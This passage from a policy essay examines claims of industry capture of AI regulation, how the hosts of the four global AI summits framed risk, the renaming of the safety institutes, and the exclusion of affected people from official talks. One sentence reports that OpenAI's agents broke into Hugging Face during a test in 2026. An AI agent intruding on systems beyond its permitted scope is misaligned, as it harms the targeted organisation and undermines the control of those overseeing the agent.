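Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped instances where either researcher found the evidence insufficient. This is a recognised method for difficult judgements, but another team with the same list could easily reach a different total.

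One of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", directly concerns who defines the problem. The researchers recorded it when officials repeated positions that industry favoured and dismissed or ignored others. They found it most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles. A minister may argue for competitiveness because a company persuaded him, or because he wants growth before an election. News reports rarely show which reason applies, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

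News reports also over-represent companies. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which representatives of technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the New York Times's quotations on AI, and civil society representatives 6 per cent. A researcher who counts arguments in the press will therefore find many company arguments, whether or not officials listen to them.

### Talk of catastrophe and talk of innovation

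Critics accuse AI companies either of promoting talk of catastrophe to win rules that favour them or of promoting talk of innovation to avoid rules. People often conflate the two accusations as "capture", but a large developer would welcome strict, binding law if the first were true and fight it if the second were.

The first accusation follows the classic theory of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. For example, if a government required an expensive licence to train a powerful model, an established company could afford one but a new competitor might not. Some evidence supports this theory. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most powerful models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and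 colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since this adds little to their own expenses and forces competitors to catch up.

Most of the experts in that study feared the opposite outcome, weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought that developers had no reason yet to seek such protection because they had not turned their products into a successful business. That reason applied in early 2024 and may not last. Another pointed out that newcomers who cannot pay for a billion-dollar training run are already shut out, regardless of the law.

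The dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, also fits the second accusation better. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the industry fought it hard. OpenAI also opposed it, but argued that such rules should be federal. That position is at least consistent with Altman's request for licences. Anthropic objected to the first version, but wrote after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

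In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with the American safety institute. The AI Now Institute takes these agreements as a sign that the government had accepted regulation led by industry expertise. A company can welcome voluntary tests and oppose binding duties without contradicting itself, and it can use the language of safety to argue for both positions.

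In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine this use of safety language. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument about file-sharing software. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law, by designing a product so that the law does not cover it or is hard to enforce, and changing the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technical safeguards for both purposes.

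Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. Meta says end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the service provider from reading a message, protects privacy and safety. Encryption also spares Meta the expense of answering police requests for messages it cannot read. In a consultation on the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that companies should prioritize privacy-protecting technologies, and that doing so would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets.

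Model evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told American officials in 2023 that government should focus on developing these tests further. Yew and Judge argue that this position favours voluntary commitments and presents companies as the technical authority, since they do much of the testing.

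The argument may still be correct, given the weaknesses in evaluations that Bengio and colleagues report. Yew and Judge accept that safeguards may work as companies claim, but they argue that officials should also ask what legal advantage a company gains. They cite Casper and colleagues, who compare demands for "evidence-based" AI policy with the delaying tactics of the tobacco debate. The scientific caution that makes an official report credible can thus help a company that wants lawmakers to wait. But company submissions show only what a company asked for, and an official may have had other reasons to wait.

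Companies and investors also accuse each other of capture. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere. They cite, among other examples, statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has promised money to candidates who oppose what it calls misguided regulation. A post on the forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for businesses that allege capture to defeat a rule. The accusation about catastrophe can therefore be used to fight regulation, just as talk of innovation can. A legislator who hears that a safety bill is a plot by large developers should find out whether those developers support it.

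### What would prove capture

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that scholars have set the standard of proof for capture too low. Several generations of researchers found that regulators' decisions matched the wishes of the regulated industry, and many called this capture. But officials may have represented the firms as they would any other constituents, or given reasonable weight to facts about the industry. The public and the industry may also have wanted the same thing.

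Airlines lose customers when aircraft crash, so an airline's support for inspections does not mean it has captured the inspector. AI developers also have commercial reasons to prevent a disaster with one of their models. If a government adopts a developer's test for biological weapons risk, the test may be good and the public may be safer for it. Wei and colleagues similarly count a case as capture only if company influence produced an outcome against the public interest.

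The British paper of October 2023 does not meet that standard. A company document may plausibly have influenced the official one, but nobody has shown that the government would otherwise have chosen something better for the public. Showing this would require evidence such as an earlier draft with stricter terms and a record that companies contacted officials before the officials weakened it. Researchers can sometimes get close to such evidence by comparing company submissions with successive drafts.

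The standard is hard to apply to agenda-setting, however, because officials who never considered an alternative will have left no stricter draft in the files. A researcher who insists on finding such a draft will detect crude lobbying but miss the influence that most of the 2024 experts worried about. The best available substitute is probably to compare governments that worked closely with developers with those that did not, although countries differ in many other ways.

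Capture is also a matter of degree, and Moss and Carpenter stress in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that it varies from one regulation or agency to another. A safety rule may favour large developers and still leave the public better off than no rule, so evidence of industry influence is a reason to examine the rule but not necessarily to repeal it.

### Scientists without company ties

The fear of losing control over machines is older than any AI industry that could profit from it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had not intended. Bengio, who has spent most of his career in universities, now raises the same danger. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. If university scientists reach these conclusions, companies cannot be the only source of official concern.

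Birhane and colleagues reply that university research is less independent than it looks. Companies control much of the data, computing power and money that AI researchers need. Some scholars hold a company post but publish under a university's name, and companies also fund doctorates and sponsor leading conferences. Birhane and colleagues quote Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, who wrote that companies "make the water in which AI research swims".

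The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies can support people who already agree with them, without paying anyone to change their mind. So a scientist may be sincere about catastrophic risk and still owe some of her prominence to a company that liked her conclusions.

But company funding cannot by itself explain why some scientists worry about catastrophe and others about discrimination. The sponsored conferences that Birhane and colleagues list are venues for research on algorithmic harms, so company money also reaches scholars of present harms. Sponsorship evidently did not stop Wei and colleagues or Birhane and colleagues from presenting their criticism of the industry at conferences on that list.

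A fairer test would compare what researchers with and without company money say about the same risks and what they recommend. Companies may influence researchers' views on remedies more than their views on dangers. A scientist can agree with Anthropic that a model could help someone build a biological weapon without agreeing that Anthropic should decide when the model is too dangerous to release.

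## The view that governments frame risk to suit their own interests

Frontier developers attended all four global AI summits, but company influence alone cannot explain why the summit declarations differ so much. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments warned of catastrophic harm. In New Delhi in 2026, a much larger group of governments endorsed a text that never mentions risk. Some observers attribute the differences mainly to the host government. The host chooses the theme and the guests, writes the first draft, and seeks benefits such as investment, prestige or a role between larger powers.

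This view differs from the claim of capture because the interest served is the government's own. It does not assume bad faith, since a minister who believes AI will make her country richer can sincerely regard slow adoption as the main danger. But the host presents the resulting framing as the agreed opinion of dozens of governments, and readers may take it for a neutral account of the risks.

### Four hosts and four declarations

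The four official texts are short enough to compare word by word. They are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024); the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from Paris; and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). In the table, the count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and the count for "safety" excludes "safe".

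| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Host's stated aim | A shared understanding of frontier risks and the need for action | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | AI in the public interest, and investment in European AI | Wider access to AI, skills and growth |
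| Guests | About 100 participants, including China and leading developers | Leaders of ten countries and the EU online, then ministers and company executives | Participants from over 100 countries, including companies and civil society | Officials, business leaders and researchers |
| Papers beforehand | Introduction setting the scope; paper on frontier risks | Interim scientific report, commissioned by Britain, the co-host | Statement of French aims; draft declaration, which leaked | Draft declaration, for governments only |
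| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Who signed | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Ten countries and the EU, without China | About 60 countries and blocs, including China | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, Britain, China and Russia |
| Who refused | Nobody who attended | No leader at the session | The US and Britain | No leading AI power |

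The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "safe". It has a passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In the Paris statement, the only risk mentioned is to "information integrity", and three of the four uses of "safety" are in one paragraph, which is mostly about the earlier summits.

These word counts are crude. The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, but not by enough to explain a fall from 18 to zero. The Seoul figures cover only the leaders' declaration, not the separate statement that ministers at the summit issued the next day about guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks". A missing word also doesn't prove that a government is unconcerned. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, for example, had contributed a foreword to that month's International AI Safety Report. Officials may leave concerns out of a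 text that needs nearly 90 signatures even when they would readily express them under their own names.

### How Britain narrowed the subject in 2023

The UK government settled most of the Bletchley agenda in September 2023, when it published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants. It focused the summit on misuse and loss of control. It also acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation, but said these were best dealt with through existing international bodies and each country's own policies.

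They also limited the event to about 100 participants, drawn from people and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area". The first of the five objectives was a shared understanding of frontier risks "and the need for action", so the agenda already assumed that action was needed.

A week before the summit, the UK government published a discussion paper called *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, now titled *Frontier AI* on its website. Officials said in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, that the paper drew on intelligence assessments and would inform the discussions. One annex, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), refers openly to "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time.

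A diagram in the paper showed that officials had included frontier models and any narrow system (one built for a single task) with dangerous abilities in the summit's scope, but excluded less advanced general models and "low risk narrow systems". Officials used that label as if it were settled which narrow systems are low-risk, but people disagree about some of them, such as a program that decides who keeps their health insurance. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, raised this point in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

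The September introduction narrowed the discussion more than the discussion paper did. The paper covered bias, jobs and false information as well as misuse and loss of control. It reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and it called the catastrophic version "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Its reviewers included both Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about much of this, although they only commented on the draft.

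The paper had its own frame. It said it focused on evidence for risks, and it named as the "overarching risk" a loss of trust in AI that would deny future generations its benefits. This treats the danger partly as an obstacle to adoption, which suited a government that wanted both a safety summit and an AI industry.

British officials then presented their own categories as the summit's findings. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) titled the first roundtable "Risks to Global Safety from Frontier AI Misuse". A minister later said, in a written answer published by the UK Parliament, that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. He said the discussion paper and demonstrations by a British government taskforce had informed them. The host had thus set the topic, supplied much of the evidence and written the official record of what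 attendees concluded. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a landmark agreement that recognised "a shared consensus".

The guest list also affected what was discussed. China was one of nine countries at Bletchley that, according to CSIS, did not belong to the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS also noted that when participants discussed cyberattacks, they seemed to consider only those by non-state groups, while officials in Washington worried a good deal about China. The hosts had persuaded China to come, so they had good reason to talk about criminals and terrorists instead.

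But the guests did not simply accept the British agenda. In the declaration, governments called issues including fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight "critically important". Delegates also judged that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk. Campaign groups, most of which were not invited, objected to the agenda's narrow scope.

### What South Korea, France and India wanted

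South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where safety became one of three goals. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, used the leaders' session to promote a Korean safety institute and a "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI industry. Ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul declaration. The same group had met ten AI companies on the second day at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not part of that group. The Seoul leaders promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley declaration, which China had signed.

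France wanted investment, and before the Paris summit the president's office (Élysée, 2025) wrote of making Europe attractive and producing international AI "champions". At the summit, President Macron played on Donald Trump's slogan about drilling for oil, telling his audience to "plug, baby, plug" because France had electricity to spare (Euronews, 2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts the investment France announced at more than €109 billion. DFRLab (2025) made the change from safety to competition its headline: *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*.

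French organisers also played down the danger. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risk as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the declaration. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. RUSI adds that current harms also got little attention, so France had not simply shifted its focus from catastrophic risk to current harms.

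The drafts of the Paris summit statement complicate the case against France. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) describes an early version in which governments committed to "clear monitoring" of the voluntary promises made at the earlier summits. In the draft of 30 January and in the final text, they only "note" those promises. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), an official copy dated 7 February, has the same weak sentence. If the organisers wrote the early version, they began with a stronger position on safety than the one they published.

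*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported lower ambitions on human rights, job protection and the environment, as well as on safety. France had put sustainability in the statement's title and had no obvious reason to say less about it. Jessica Galissaire, an expert, told Euronews that a text so many countries must accept often ends in platitudes. This explanation fits the drafts at least as well as French self-interest does, though neither identifies who asked for which cut.

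The two governments that refused to sign had different complaints. American officials reportedly disliked wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI", and Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. According to The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025), the prime minister's spokesman said Britain would only sign what was in its "national interests", which critics of summit diplomacy could cite as direct support for their view.

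India had users and engineers but fewer leading AI models than the United States or China. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a display of India's wish to be a counterweight to both. The summit's declaration is mainly about affordable access, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. These priorities suit a country in India's position, for which the danger is that a few others will keep the technology to themselves. The hosts also wanted investment, and Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* reports more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

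The Indian government's broadcaster counted 88 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration and wrote of a "global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and social good (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The list on an Indian embassy's website has 89 names, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Much of the declaration was settled before the summit began, since a draft dated 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026) matches the final text almost word for word.

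The draft is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, and India may have chosen to omit "risk" or another government may have made the omission a condition. The United States, which had refused the Paris text, accepted this one. The text's ten uses of "voluntary" and its praise for "industry-led voluntary measures" probably helped. Safety did come up at the event itself. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes a speech that put "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI.

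The 2027 Geneva summit will be another test of this view. Switzerland has less need than France or India to present itself as a rival to the AI powers, and many UN agencies are based in Geneva. If hosts shape declarations to suit their own interests, the Geneva declaration should contain more on international law and institutions than the New Delhi text did, and that language should appear in early drafts.

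### New names for the safety institutes and a new subject for the G7

The same change took place outside the summits. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. It also said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been one of its subjects until then.

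In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would test AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine systems from rival countries, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

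Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies but kept catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks on the agenda, because these fall within the remit of interior and defence ministries. Discrimination lost priority. In terms of the example of the intruding AI agent, officials had moved from the safety reading towards the security one, and those in Washington had also adopted some of the competitiveness reading. Both bodies went on testing advanced models, so the new names are better evidence of how ministers wanted to present the work than of what the testers did each day.

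The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, changed its emphasis too. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, it produced the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In June 2025, at a summit Canada hosted in Kananaskis, its leaders issued *AI for Prosperity*, a statement mainly about helping small businesses and public services adopt AI and about the energy AI needs. Canada's government, elected that April, had campaigned on economic growth. But the other six governments also endorsed the statement, so Canada's priorities cannot be the whole explanation.

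### China's conferences and proposals

China has attended other governments' summits while building its own forums. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. It also said every country had an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers. The United States was then restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so opposing such barriers clearly served China's interests.

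At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the Chinese government published a plan for global AI governance. Days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own plan, titled *Winning the Race*. China's offer of shared benefits appealed to countries that had no prospect of winning an AI race. The signatories in Paris had already listed the Shanghai conference as one of the events where they would follow up on their commitments.

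China endorsed both the Bletchley declaration, which mentions risk 18 times, and the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention it. Its officials seem to care more about who takes part than about how much a text says on risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it would be hard for a Chinese official to convey the point of Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

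A frame can serve a government's interests and still be accurate. China has a strategic reason to complain that a few countries dominate AI, but the UN's scientific panel reported much the same thing.

### "Super intelligence" in September 2026

The American government changed its language again in September 2026. In the middle of the month President Trump was still rejecting guardrails for AI and thought the right president was protection enough (Axios, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It is voluntary and no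 court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

CSIS quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. For years the word was used mostly by people who feared losing control of such a system. The White House came to use it for something America should both build and supervise. On the day of the signing, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

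*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) covers the United States' announcement, after Trump met Xi in September, of a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the name, but China said only that it valued the American use of it. A day later, the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). This plainer name leaves room for chips, trade and access to technology, all of which China has wanted to discuss. It may also just be the phrase Chinese diplomats normally use, so the difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that China chose the name to suit its interests.

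### Whether hosts followed companies or new evidence

Two rival explanations could account for the same record. Governments may have taken their account of risk from the AI industry, or they may have responded to what scientists and testers discovered. The dates help to separate the explanations, because each one predicts different turning points:

- If governments serve their own interests, the language should change when a new host or a new government takes over, and different governments should be able to move in opposite directions at once.
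- If they follow industry, official language should change some weeks or months after company language does, in every country where those companies have influence.
- If they follow evidence, concern should rise after alarming findings and fall only when later findings are reassuring.

The events of 2023 fit all three. GPT-4 surprised many researchers when it appeared in March, and Britain was looking for an international role. But the government's vocabulary suggests industry influence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that four AI companies launched a joint body in July and defined "frontier" models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the definition it used for the summit closely resembled the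 companies'.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected in July that the companies' definition was a moving target that exempted existing models. British officials borrowed the term but dropped this exemption, which was probably the feature most convenient for the companies. Their definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it included products already on sale.

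The evidence on AI risk does not explain well how governments framed it over the next two years. The Paris signatories made no substantial commitments on safety, even though the first full International AI Safety Report had come out only weeks earlier. *The Paris Summit*, a paper from the Brussels think tank EPC, calls this contrast telling. The 2026 edition of the report described more real attacks that used AI, yet the New Delhi declaration dropped the word "risk" altogether. Diplomats may have had too little time to absorb the first edition before Paris. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister, told Bengio there that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese. But governments had had a year to read it by the time of New Delhi.

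Industry influence is a somewhat better explanation. In Paris, OpenAI said Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it overhauled its rules. The European Commission's president promised there to cut red tape, and on the same day the Commission said it was dropping its proposal for a law on AI liability. But companies wanted different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the risks of AI to be central to the next summit, and the New Delhi declaration ignored them. Anyone who claims that governments followed industry therefore has to specify which companies they followed, preferably before seeing the result.

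The American record in 2025 is the best evidence for self-interest. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the presidency changed hands, and the official message changed far more than the technology or the leading companies did. Britain is a harder case because Labour took office in July 2024 but kept the institute's old name for seven months, until less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. Britain's interests may well have changed when its main ally's government did, but the same argument could explain almost any decision, including keeping the name.

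The view's main weakness is that it can be made to fit opposite outcomes. If France had produced a strong text on safety, a sceptic could have said that Macron wanted the prestige of leading on safety. The explanation is only convincing where the government stated its aims in advance, as the Élysée did before the Paris summit and British officials did before Bletchley. Even then, the timing doesn't show whether a declaration reflects the interests of a government that wants data centres or a company that wants to build them, since both want the same declaration at the same time.

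The rival explanations better fit the timing of events in September 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for coordination on the speed of AI development. The accord followed on 29 September. No new government had taken office, although congressional elections were five weeks away. The change in official language came after both an alarming incident and appeals from industry, as the rival explanations predict.

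They do less to explain what Trump signed. OpenAI had asked for binding rules, and the incidents gave him grounds to impose them. He chose a voluntary accord that let him claim to supervise AI without slowing it down.

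## The view that official discussion leaves out affected people and present harms

President Trump signed the September 2026 accord with the heads of six AI companies. Nobody signed for the workers, patients or borrowers about whom AI systems already make decisions. Since the first summit in 2023, critics have objected that governments invite companies, officials and a few scientists but exclude the people AI affects. They usually also say that talk of catastrophic risk takes attention away from present harms.

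The same campaigners often complain that official discussion excludes affected people and that it neglects present harms, but either complaint could be true without the other. A summit full of trade unionists might spend two days on biological weapons, and a committee of company executives might write only about biased hiring software. Guest lists can largely settle whether governments exclude people. It is harder to show that talk of catastrophe displaces work on present harms, because that requires evidence that officials would have done more about them if they had heard less about catastrophe.

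### The letter to Rishi Sunak

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories, along with the main American, European and international union federations.

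Some signatories had advised the government. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Lawrence had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government quietly disbanded that September.

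The letter called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers AI affected most. Its examples included algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using biometric surveillance or discredited crime-prediction software. Its main demand, in the full text published by the TUC, was that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm get "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". The signatories did not ask for a particular law or number of seats, or say who should choose the communities' representatives. This made the letter easier for a hundred groups to sign, but gave the government few specific proposals to accept or refuse.

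They argued that dealing with current problems would prepare governments for future ones, and they did not ask Sunak to drop catastrophic risk. In a Sky News report that Newsio (2023) republished, Mary Towers of the TUC said the government could address hypothetical risks, but not "at the expense of dealing with existing harms".

Officials had already given some of their reasons. Earlier in October, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, announced that only 100 people would attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That explains the number of places, but not how the organisers divided them. On 26 October Sunak said people need not lose sleep over existential risks, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if those risks came about. This is a reason to discuss extreme risks, and it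 would still apply if more union officials attended.

After the summit, the UK government described it as a meeting of governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academia. In December the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a parliamentary committee that her department had been clear it needed civil society as well as academics and scientists. She was explaining where the department found its expertise, and the adviser she named was Yoshua Bengio (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Bengio is an excellent choice for a government that lacks technical knowledge, but his role is not to represent people affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm.

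The signatories had called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", and the government's account is compatible with that. Some civil society groups did attend, but CSIS reported that most of those in London for the summit met at the British Library instead because they were not on the guest list.

### The People's Panel

The AI Fringe, held partly at the British Library, was a separate series of events meant to broaden the discussion beyond frontier models and include groups that such debates usually miss. Connected by Data used the Fringe to try a different way of choosing participants. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in random selection, picked 12 members of the public for the People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) says their task was to attend the Fringe, discuss it with the help of professional facilitators, and write recommendations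 for government, industry, civil society and academia.

The People's Panel on AI worked for four days. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that on the second day of the summit, the panel heard speakers on the future of work, then watched and discussed a recording of the previous day's closing session at the summit. The panel presented its recommendations on 3 November.

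The members also reviewed how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), they were glad to hear about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of AI safety. These 12 people, at least, did not seem to think governments had to choose between AI safety and the other subjects.

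Random selection avoids a weakness of open letters, whose signatories appoint themselves. But 12 people cannot represent a country. If organisers drew names purely by lot, a minority that made up 5 per cent of the population would be absent from more than half of such panels. Organisers can correct for a few characteristics, such as age and region, but 12 places are too few to correct for many.

The panel also had no official standing, and no minister had commissioned its recommendations or promised to answer them. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) mentioned one outside reference to the panel's work, in an account of an event on AI and climate change by the charity Global Action Plan, and asked readers to report any others. Still, one member said the experience had left them with "a lot of hope".

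Belgium officially backed a similar exercise in 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends between February and April to discuss AI in Europe. Negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could still comment on how governments should apply the law, but it was too late to influence what the law covered.

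A permanent assembly would avoid this problem because it would already exist when a government began drafting. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends one, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. It also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey shows demand for more influence, but an assembly would meet that demand only if officials acted on some of its recommendations.

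### Whether participants need technical expertise

A government could reply that most people cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether a developer's test for this is any good. At a two-day meeting with 100 places, it will learn more from people who build and test models than from members of the public. Sunak asked in his October speech how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and people chosen at random would not have given it that understanding.

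People who work with an AI system, or whose lives depend on its decisions, often know things that its designers do not. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research on AI systems for managing forests and wildfires. These systems helped people understand large areas but offered little to field workers who already knew the land. An official who heard only from the vendor would probably have overestimated the benefit.

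Many of the questions at a summit are not technical. Scientists can estimate how likely an accident is, but they have no special authority on how much risk a country should accept, who should bear it or which danger should be discussed first. The objection about expertise is therefore convincing when officials design a test for biological weapons risk, but much less so when they write an agenda.

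Deciding who should count as affected is harder. Union officials and campaigners are professionals too. The International Trade Union Confederation, which signed the letter, has 191 million members, few of whom are likely to have read it. People who fear human extinction will add that everyone is affected, including those who have never used a chatbot. The choice of representatives depends on which danger the organisers have in mind, so organisers can settle part of the argument when they decide whom to invite.

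Other official discussions have left out the same kinds of people as Bletchley did. Among the American state committees that Migineishvili and colleagues studied, Connecticut's committee held seven meetings with more than 20 speakers, all with some expertise in AI or its regulation. Kentucky's heard from government representatives and people at Microsoft and Google. Fewer committees included labour organisations or community groups, although Wisconsin's report said workers should "have a seat at the table". The researchers repeat a warning from earlier work that such processes can become mainly a performance of social responsibility.

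There is good evidence that governments often leave affected people out of the meetings they convene, but much less evidence about how including them would change the outcome. For example, the New Jersey committee took most of its outside participants from industry, but nobody knows what it would have written if it had heard from nurses and warehouse workers instead.

### How talk of catastrophe could displace present harms

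Some critics argue that discussion of advanced AI risk displaces discussion of present harms because official attention is scarce. Ministries have limited staff, parliaments have limited time, and the Bletchley summit lasted two days. When officials discuss rogue AI, they have less time for welfare algorithms. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, argues that Britain did not need to devote its full effort to frontier risks. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, has tracked harmful automated decisions about welfare payments, credit scores and police reports.

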